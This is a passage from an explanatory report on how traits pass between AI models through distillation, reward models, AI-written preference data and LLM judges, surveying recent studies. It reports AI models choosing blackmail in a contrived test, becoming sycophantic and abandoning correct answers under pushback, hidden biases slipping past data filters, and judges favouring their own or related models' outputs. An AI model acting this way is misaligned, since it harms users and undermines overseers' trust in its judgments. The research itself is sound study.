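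In-house teachers such as DeepSeek's specialists share a starting point with the student, which also has full access to their probabilities, so any hidden trait of theirs could easily pass into the final model. Nobody has shown this happening at a lab of that size, and the transfer of a preference for bears in a small model is weak evidence that a political opinion would transfer in a large one.

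### Filtering ordinary text

Most distillation uses sentences, which give a trait more ways to pass to the student. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers prompted a teacher to favour something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it answer everyday instructions. The researchers removed any answer that referred to the favoured subject, first with fixed rules and then with a language model that looked for even subtle signs. Students from other model families still acquired the preference, an effect called phantom transfer.

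This is at least partly because the filter missed things. Feng and colleagues listed words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found one of them in about one answer in 200. They then gave a sample of the supposedly clean answers to a newer judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rejected about half of those with a listed word and 2% of the others. Low-rank students trained on data that Gemini had filtered still named Catholicism about half as often as before, even though the trait was named in Gemini's instructions.

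A list of suspicious words that helps filter one teacher's data may not work for another's. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the vocabulary linked to a bias seems to depend on which model wrote the data. It also cites an experiment in which a bias passed through faithful paraphrases, and even through text that openly contradicted it.

Filtering can change the data in other ways. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compared filtered task records from a biased teacher with records from the original model on the same prompts. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's records and almost none of the original model's. In the records that remained, the biased teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long, compared with about 65 for the original model, and a simple classifier that used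 only words could still tell the two sets apart perfectly.

In 8 of 10 conditions, students acquired more of the trait where the filter had discarded more of the data. That pattern could be chance, or it might reflect stronger teachers, which both pass on more of a trait and lose more of their output to a filter. Either way, discarding many answers doesn't show a developer that the rest are safe.

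### Different teachers for Gemini 3 Flash

All of these teachers had traits that researchers had put there on purpose. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied three that had turned up in Google's own Gemini 3 Flash, after finding that filters on its fine-tuning data often failed to remove such traits:

- Negative emotion: the researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and another model rated the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.
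- Date confusion: the model summarised documents dated 2026, in 800 prompts, and the researchers counted how often it doubted that the year really was 2026.
- Blackmail: in a highly contrived scenario, the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, and the researchers counted how often it took it.

The team wanted to know whether these traits came from pretraining, from the prompts used in fine-tuning or from the answers. They drew 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, a model that showed none of the three traits to the same degree, and prepared four sets of answers. One set was Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote one of the others. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Since the student and the prompts stayed the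 same, any difference between the resulting models had to come from the answers.

Date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers. The student's scores also rose and fell with the teacher's when Kimi and GLM were the teachers. Pretraining had therefore not made these traits permanent in Gemini 3 Flash, and a developer could avoid them by choosing another teacher.

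Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, and it made little difference which model answered them. The researchers suspect the cause is something specific to Gemini's usual prompts or to Gemini's answers to them, but they didn't investigate further.

### Deleting answers and replacing them

The researchers next looked for the answers responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. They then trained Gemini 3 Flash again on different mixtures, with the same pattern for both traits.

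| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Almost as strong as with all of Gemini's answers |

Replacing the answers to 5 to 10% of the prompts was enough to remove a trait, while deleting the same prompts did almost nothing. A likely reason is that replacement gives the student a different example to follow, but deletion leaves it with no example for those situations, so it generalizes from the remaining Gemini answers. Those answers may contain milder versions of the trait, or together they may suggest a kind of assistant that would also have it. The researchers couldn't tell which.

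Finding the right prompts took some guesswork. The team also tried prompts that led to refusals and prompts where an answer suggested the situation might be a simulation, but none of these other groups affected date confusion more than a random mixture would have. Blackmail was much easier to pass on, and almost every group affected it. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from the WildGuardMix collection, all of which Gemini or Olmo had refused, raised the blackmail rate even though these prompts made up less than 1% of the data.

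Google DeepMind doubts that subliminal learning caused these results, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different initial parameters. The student also differed from its teacher in how strongly it showed the traits, with consistently weaker date confusion but more frequent blackmail. The three traits behaved so differently from one another that a single hidden "Gemini-ness" is unlikely to explain them.

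Tang and colleagues found that preferences can pass between models that don't share initial parameters, which weakens the argument from initial parameters. But the transfer they found through numbers between different models was usually faint, while the effects in the Gemini study were large. The importance of role-play for blackmail also points to ordinary generalisation. A model that has learned to adopt roles fully may well play the blackmailer in a scenario that encourages blackmail.

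The study is informal, has only one student model and relies on other models to score the results. But a later experiment with open models found the same contrast. Its student was an NVIDIA model that learned from answers by Google's Gemma 4, which almost always chose blackmail in a similar test. The student's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts, about 4% of the data, left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a better-behaved model cut it to 9%. Negative emotion passed from teacher to student this time, from Gemma 3 to a Qwen model, and persisted after filtering.

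### What a developer can do

The same experimenter tested a trait closer to the political leanings a developer might worry about. A small Llama model learned from the answers of Qwen3.5-9B, which often denied documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A filter for sensitive Chinese topics removed only 4 of 20,000 examples. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35% of the facts in the test, up from about 1%. The small DeepSeek models had shown almost no censorship, but their test counted only refusals and official phrases.

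The experimenter then added 660 prompts about China. The denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when a more honest model did, even though the 20,000 other answers still came from Qwen.

In these tests, changing the teacher worked better than filtering its data, and the change didn't have to cover every prompt. A developer could keep Qwen as the teacher for mathematics and have another model answer the prompts most closely related to a known fault. This takes little work, since it means replacing or adding a few hundred answers. But someone has to notice the fault and work out which prompts matter, and the link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious beforehand. For faults that nobody has noticed, the best protection is to test possible teachers for conduct as well as skill before using them.

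Good traits can pass to a student by the same route. Google DeepMind points out that once a developer has trained a desirable behaviour into one teacher, for example by reinforcement learning, the developer can more easily give that behaviour to later models. The 660 honest answers made up about 3% of the Llama model's training data, yet they largely determined what it would say about China. Whoever picks the model that writes such answers therefore has a great deal of influence over the student.

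## Measurements of reward models and AI-written preference data

Besides choosing teachers, developers often choose which language model to turn into a reward model and which people or models supply the comparisons it is trained on. Researchers have measured the effects of both choices.

### The greatest thing ever

A reward model gives a number to any answer a researcher supplies, so it is easier to examine thoroughly than a chatbot. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 tokens, including emoji and scraps of computer code, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 family scored about 128,000.

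One developer had trained a reward model from Gemma and another from Llama on the same preference data. The first gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the second to variants of "Freedom".

A single question could easily produce such a contrast by accident. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computing time, they scored only the words in two lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency (pursuing individual goals, with words like "success" and "freedom") and communion (forming relationships, with words like "love" and "family"). The other covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

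For each model and question, the researchers took the median rank of the words in each category. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. This suggests the scores reflect something like a value, not just a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

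The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which statisticians call a medium effect. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random rank from the family that favoured a category would be higher than one from the other family about 61 times in 100, so the two families overlap a good deal. The labels are also relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, averaging 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

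The results for the list of moral concerns were less clear. Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher as answers to "the best thing", and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference in care words clearly reversed for "the worst thing". For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher for one question also did so for the other, so some of that difference may have little to do with values.

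### The reward implied by two language models

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same leanings in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, so the pattern was present before post-training.

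They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Rafailov and colleagues had turned the KL anchor's formula round to recover the reward from the anchor and the trained model. Christian and colleagues apply the same algebra to any two models, p₁ and p₂, even if nobody trained one from the other:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log( p₂(y | x) / p₁(y | x) ) + c(x)

This is the implicit reward from model 1 to model 2, meaning the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 if training reached its optimum. The term c(x) is the same for every answer and β only rescales the reward, so neither affects which answers rank highest.

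In practice, the raw formula is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a scrap of code a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁸, the log-ratio is 9.2. For a word that goes from 0.2 to 0.5, it is only 0.92. The researchers therefore weight the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (p₁ + p₂) × (log p₂ − log p₁)

The word now scores 0.32, and the scrap of code scores almost zero. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten particular words, including "obedience" and "tradition", then compared it with the original. Those ten words ranked as the top ten.

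Of the 85,517 tokens that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B share, "Freedom" ranked first on the score from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. The contrast also appears in larger models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### How much preference data it takes to change the leaning

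In principle, two reward models trained on the same preference data should learn the same values, whichever models they started from. To test how far this holds, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and comparisons for both. They used a collection of about 77,000 comparisons from the company Skywork, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection called Unified Feedback.

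The gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training on the Skywork data. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". About a third of the way through training, the ranks settled and the gap stopped closing. Training on more data narrowed the gap further, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close together.

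This figure doesn't carry over to other starting models. A reward model that the researchers made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the others remained after training on 106,000 comparisons. Another group's Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That group's training method was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the model's leanings. The researchers made their own reward models with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, so full fine-tuning might remove more of the difference.

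The starting model can affect the result twice, because developers commonly make the reward model and the KL anchor from the same checkpoint. In an invented example, an anchor gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and "Freedom" 0.4, and a reward model from the same checkpoint scores "Love" half a unit higher than "Freedom". At β = 1, the trained model gives "Love" a probability of 0.71. That probability would be 0.60 if the reward model scored both words equally, and 0.62 if the anchor gave both words the same probability.

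A developer could avoid this by taking the reward model from a different family, but that can weaken the results of training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models in actual reinforcement learning and found that results dropped significantly when the reward model and the model in training had different starting points, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. In one case, the reward model came from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and the model in training was a Tülu model, itself descended from Llama. Developers who want good scores therefore have a reason to use the same starting model for both.

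One-word answers are a narrow test. Two reward models could score "Freedom" and "Love" in opposite orders and still rank two long answers about divorce law the same way. Searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens have found similar patterns, but Christian and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. They measured scores and didn't train chatbots against these reward models, so their work doesn't show how much of the leaning a user would notice. All ten reward models were also open, while the leading labs keep theirs private.

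### Whose opinions score well

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used survey questions instead of single words. Elle gave seven open reward models each possible answer c to a question q and converted the scores into shares:

share of c = exp( r(q, c) ) / Σ exp( r(q, c′) )

where the sum runs over all the answers on offer. Elle then measured how closely these shares matched those of real respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

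The choice of reward model affected the fit more than the choice of respondents did. On questions from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings, the fit with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the order of groups from best to worst fit was largely similar for every model. On American opinion surveys, the average correlation between these rankings was 0.67, and for income groups it was 0.91. The fit was relatively good for people from the South and people with less formal education. Instructions to answer as a particular group did not overcome the models' biases.

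A developer who switches to a reward model with a better overall fit may therefore still favour the same people over others. A close fit also doesn't always reflect agreement with a group. A reward model that scores all answers about equally produces nearly even shares, which will look close to those of any group whose members are divided.

### Written principles and the model that applies them

Comparisons can come from a model as well as from people. Using a model's comparisons is known as AI feedback and goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers.

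The researchers began with a model that was helpful but would also help with harmful requests. They had it answer such requests, criticise each answer against a written principle, and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model produced two answers to each of many harmful prompts, and a separate feedback model chose between them using one of 16 principles, drawn at random each time. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

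The researchers took each label from the feedback model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)", rescaled to add up to 1, rather than from a written verdict. If the model gave (A) 0.30 and (B) 0.10, the label was 75% for (A). They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant about as helpful as assistants trained on human labels, and less harmful. It rarely evaded questions, but with too much training it became preachy and added stock reassurances to its answers.

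Bai and colleagues saw transparency as one of the main advantages of using written principles, because anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can take in tens of thousands of private human labels. They said they chose the principles in "a fairly ad hoc" way and thought a wider group should revise them. But a principle that mentions a wise person doesn't define wisdom, so the feedback model's training determined what the word meant in each of 182,831 cases. The feedback model was usually a pretrained one, and Christian and colleagues later found leanings toward agency or communion in models of that kind.

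### One commercial model as the labeller

Anthropic wrote the principles and owned the model that applied them. Open developers had no comparable model, so they paid to use another company's. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known collection of preference data made this way. For each of 63,967 instructions, four models drawn from a pool of 17 wrote answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced about 340,000 comparisons, more than any earlier public collection, all based on GPT-4's judgments.

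To check GPT-4's judgment, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. It agreed with the students' majority 68.6% of the time.

On 266 of these pairs, the researchers compared how often GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet preferred their own model's answer over a rival's with how often the human majority preferred the same answer.

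| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| Human majority | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

GPT-4's average is only three points from the human average, but it was about 15 points too high on UltraChat and 11 points too low on Evol-Instruct, and these errors nearly cancel. A developer who had used Claude instead would have gotten noticeably different labels for the same answers.

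### Equal accuracy, different tastes

A judge's agreement rate with people gives little information about which pairs it gets wrong. Two judges that each match the human choice on 70% of pairs produce identical labels if they err on the same pairs. If their errors never overlap, they disagree on 60% of pairs, and reward models trained on their labels could end up with quite different tendencies.

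Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked for such habits in four open-weight judges. The judges compared 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Researchers in the relevant fields had already compared the same pairs. Hou and colleagues then estimated how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning, with the other features held fixed. The table shows the change in that chance, in percentage points, when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

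| Who compared the answers | More varied sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | No clear effect |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

Training on Skywork's labels would reward a model for citing sparingly, while training on Gemma's or Qwen's would not. Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers, but Skywork, the only one of the four that its developer had trained specifically as a judge, did not. The human researchers showed no reliable preference about length on these questions, though other experts in a smaller second collection strongly preferred longer answers.

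These are correlations, and the comparison with people isn't entirely fair because the judges couldn't open the cited papers. That limitation doesn't explain the differences among the four judges, since they all saw the same text and instructions. Hou and colleagues conclude that accuracy against human ratings can hide a judge's peculiarities. Accuracy can also miss problems in reward models. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that reward models learned from unstable preference labels without any visible change in the standard measures.

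### What open developers use now

One response is to use many labellers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave much the same guidelines to human annotators and to 16 models and AI research tools, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of the later ones could search the web. Using many labellers should dilute a bias that only one of them has, such as Skywork-Critic's bias against citations. It would do less to reduce the bias toward length, which three of Hou's four judges shared.

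Another response is to do without a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that the usefulness of preference data depends mainly on the difference in quality between two answers, and less on how good either answer is. For about half of its comparisons, a large model therefore wrote the preferred answer and a small model from the same family wrote the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the breakdown for the 7-billion-parameter assistant. In 125,000 pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. In another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged answers from 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations.

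The pairs without a judge still contain a standard. Suppose model C wrote every preferred answer and model R every rejected one. Given two unlabelled answers, y and y′, Bayes's rule gives the probability that C wrote y and R wrote y′:

σ( log( C(y) / R(y) ) − log( C(y′) / R(y′) ) )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log( C(y) / R(y) ) as the reward, which is the implicit reward from R to C. Training on such pairs rewards everything that distinguishes the large model from the small one, including both quality and habits that nobody meant to reward.

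Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work this out for a single feature of style. If C shows the feature in a share c of its answers and R in a share d, someone who looks only at that feature can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

½ + ½ × |c − d|

If C uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and R in 30%, the accuracy is 75%, and adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it. With many models in the pool, the winner will sometimes be the one that uses fewer bullet points, so bullet points predict the winner less reliably.

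Curci and colleagues also tested the method on a small OLMo 2 model. Training it on the original comparisons, which used many models and an LLM judge, raised its average score on four tests by 4.8 points. Training it on comparisons from single pairs of models lowered the score by 0.1 points on average. For most of the models they trained, using more models without a judge made up part of the difference.

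Blank and colleagues also found a change in behavior. They took 1,000 factual questions that a model had answered correctly, told the model it was wrong, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The Olmo 3 assistant switched 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% afterwards. Training only on the Qwen pairs raised the rate to 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as the better ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

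The likely reason is that Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 students with different pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the students gave in. Yet the preferred answers in the comparisons endorsed the user's position slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), and removing the 60,000 most suspicious comparisons made no real difference.

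The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged produced less than half of the increase, probably because no single model wrote all the winning answers. The researchers tested only student models with seven to eight billion parameters, on one kind of question. But the Olmo 3 developers picked the two Qwen models because they differed in quality, and training on their answers also made the developers' assistant back down when the assistant was right.

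## Tests of LLM judges: do they favour themselves and their relatives

An LLM judge's preferences can affect a model both during and after training. During training, the judge's verdicts become preference labels or rewards, as GPT-4.1's did for the Olmo 3 assistant. The same judge or a related model may later rank the finished model on a leaderboard. If that judge favours its own developer's style, training rewards the model for adopting the style, and the leaderboard then ranks the model higher for having it. A high rank may also make the model more popular as a teacher, which would spread the style further.

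### Early evidence

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng ran the best-known early test in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without naming the writers. They asked every question in both orders and averaged the probabilities, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

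The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, but they could compare the judges with each other. Suppose GPT-4 assigns a probability of 0.7 that its own summary is better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 assigns a probability of 0.6 that its own is better. These add up to 1.3, but they would add up to 1 if the judges agreed. The sums were above 1 for every pair of models. This shows that the judges disagreed in their own favour, but not which of them was wrong.

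GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. They suspected that recognition caused the preference, but accepted that a correlation couldn't prove this. In a further test, they showed the judges labels saying who wrote each summary, and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two article collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary had their own label, but on the other, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

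### Bias or a better answer?

A judge may also choose its own answer because that answer is better. A strong model compared with weak rivals should choose its own answers nearly every time, so a high rate of doing so can't show bias without an independent measure of the answers' quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings for this. They collected 5,364 answers, from nine models responding to 596 prompts, and had three trained annotators rate each one on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then rated the answers too. Leaving out some terms for differences among the rated qualities, the researchers fitted this equation:

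judge's score = c + b × (human score) + s × (own answer) + f × (relative's answer)

The constant c allows for harsh and lenient judges, and b measures how closely a judge follows the human ratings. "Own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so s measures the judge's self-preference. Similarly, f measures its family preference. In the researchers' illustration, c is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25. If people rate the judge's answer and a rival's at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the rival's 0.4.

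GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's scores differed by only about 0.02, about the size of the self-preference, so the choice of judge could have changed which model came first.

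But human ratings are an imperfect standard. If the judge detects that one answer is slightly better and the annotators don't, the equation counts the difference as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with models' ratings in place of human ones and got similar results, which makes annotator error a less likely explanation.

Other studies use cheaper standards. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "gold judgments", the majority verdict of three models that are not under test. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check which answer is right. It found that much of the stronger models' apparent self-preference on these questions was deserved. However, gold judgments may contain the biases of the models that produce them, and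 a judge's preferences should matter least on questions with a single right answer.

### Votes for a wrong answer

Even a vote for one's own wrong answer need not be favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem will often have trouble recognising the right solution, so it may simply be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed a correction for this in January 2026. They take the questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and a reference answer was better. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and ask the judge to choose again:

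corrected self-preference = average of ( v(own answer) − v(peers' answers) )

Here v is the probability the judge gives to the inferior answer being the better one.

In an invented example, a judge got three problems wrong. When it compares its wrong answers with the right ones, it gives its wrong answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, an average of 0.6. It gives its peers' wrong answers to the same problems 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.5. The uncorrected figure of 60% overstates the judge's bias towards its own work, because it would have made most of those mistakes whoever had written the wrong answer. Only the difference between the averages, 10 percentage points, is specific to its own answers.

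The table gives some of the real results. The figures for peers' answers follow from the other two columns.

| Judge and test | Votes for own inferior answer | Votes for peers' inferior answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, school and professional knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
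| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, and the correction removed about 90% of the self-preference on average. Only two of 11 judges still favoured themselves by a statistically significant margin on mathematics, but seven did on the knowledge test. Some of these figures are based on few examples, such as the mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B, which used just 20 problems. The researchers also had judges reason step by step before voting, which had looked promising in earlier work, but the results were inconsistent and some Qwen judges became more biased.

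The GPT-4 row comes from a rerun of the 2024 summary experiment that made the effect well known, and the correction removes the effect there. But GPT-5, a relative of GPT-4, decided which summaries were inferior, which weakens this result. If GPT-5 was lenient toward GPT-4's summaries, the ones it still marked as inferior would have been especially poor, and so easy for GPT-4 to reject.

The choice of peers may also make the correction too strong. Most models in the study came from the Qwen, Llama or Gemma families, so some of a judge's peers were its relatives. If the judge also favours its relatives, subtracting its votes for them removes real favouritism along with the guesswork.

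Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer both times when other models had written the pair. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 points in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of 23 points against itself. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine were biased against themselves and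 three were close to neutral.

The subtraction probably doesn't remove general preferences for a style or length, though the researchers intended it to. Either answer in an outside pair could be the designated one, so these preferences average out across those pairs. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias of the most biased judges by an average of 31.5% by having them compare answers on five qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity, and counting each verdict as a vote.

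### Students of a related model

A judge that favours its own style may also favour any model that has learned that style. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Preference Leakage* (2025; presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026), using student models whose teachers they knew. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another.

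Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and the 60% from the related judge is 20% above that. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students. Both judges compare the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a high score.

For the Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen2.5-14B students showed the same pattern. Every high score involved Gemini, so much of the effect may come from Gemini's judgments differing from those of the other two judges. The score can't show which judge in a pair is biased.

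Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. The two could be the same model, one could inherit from the other, or both could belong to the same family. The figures are for Mistral-7B students judged by models from OpenAI and Google.

| Relation between judge and data-writing model | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's text, and reused the same prompts | 19.3% |
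| The writer had learned from the judge's text, and used new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The inheritance results are especially relevant to the market of teachers described earlier, where B had learned from A. In this experiment, a student of GPT-4o taught a second student, and the score was almost as high as for a direct student. A developer that trains on B's answers might therefore do well on a leaderboard judged by A without using A or knowing that B had learned from it.

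There is some evidence outside the laboratory that LLM judges favour themselves and their relatives. The Vicuna models, trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. The comparison covers just three Vicuna models, so it is only suggestive.

The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, so recognition is an unlikely cause of preference leakage. A small classifier trained for that task was right 82.4% of the time, so the students did have distinctive styles. This suggests that rewriting the answers before judging them could reduce the leakage. When another model neutralised the style of the answers, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Changing only the wording lowered it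 to 11.2%.

In a separate test against human verdicts, though, rewriting the answers did not reduce GPT-4's bias toward its students. Paraphrasing changed a measure of that bias from 17.8 to 18.7, while adjusting GPT-4's scores using a held-out set of examples reduced it to 7.3. Rewriting can also remove things a judge ought to reward, such as a clear layout. The adjustment looks like the better remedy, but calculating it requires knowing which models are the judge's students.

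### Similar mistakes and family preference

Two models can be alike without any documented link between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. One likely reason is that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it has learned the same error, such as a false date. Self-preference could be partly an extreme case of this, since no other model makes mistakes as similar to the judge's as the judge itself does.

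*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) measured family preference among four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared the families' answers to 194 prompts, with every pair shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own model family by comparing different judges' support for the same family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a difference of 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families gave a different result, with the Qwen judge favouring Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge appearing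 neutral. The Yi judge appeared neutral on this measure only because Yi's answers were weaker and received less support from the other judges too, whereas Qwen's answers received more.

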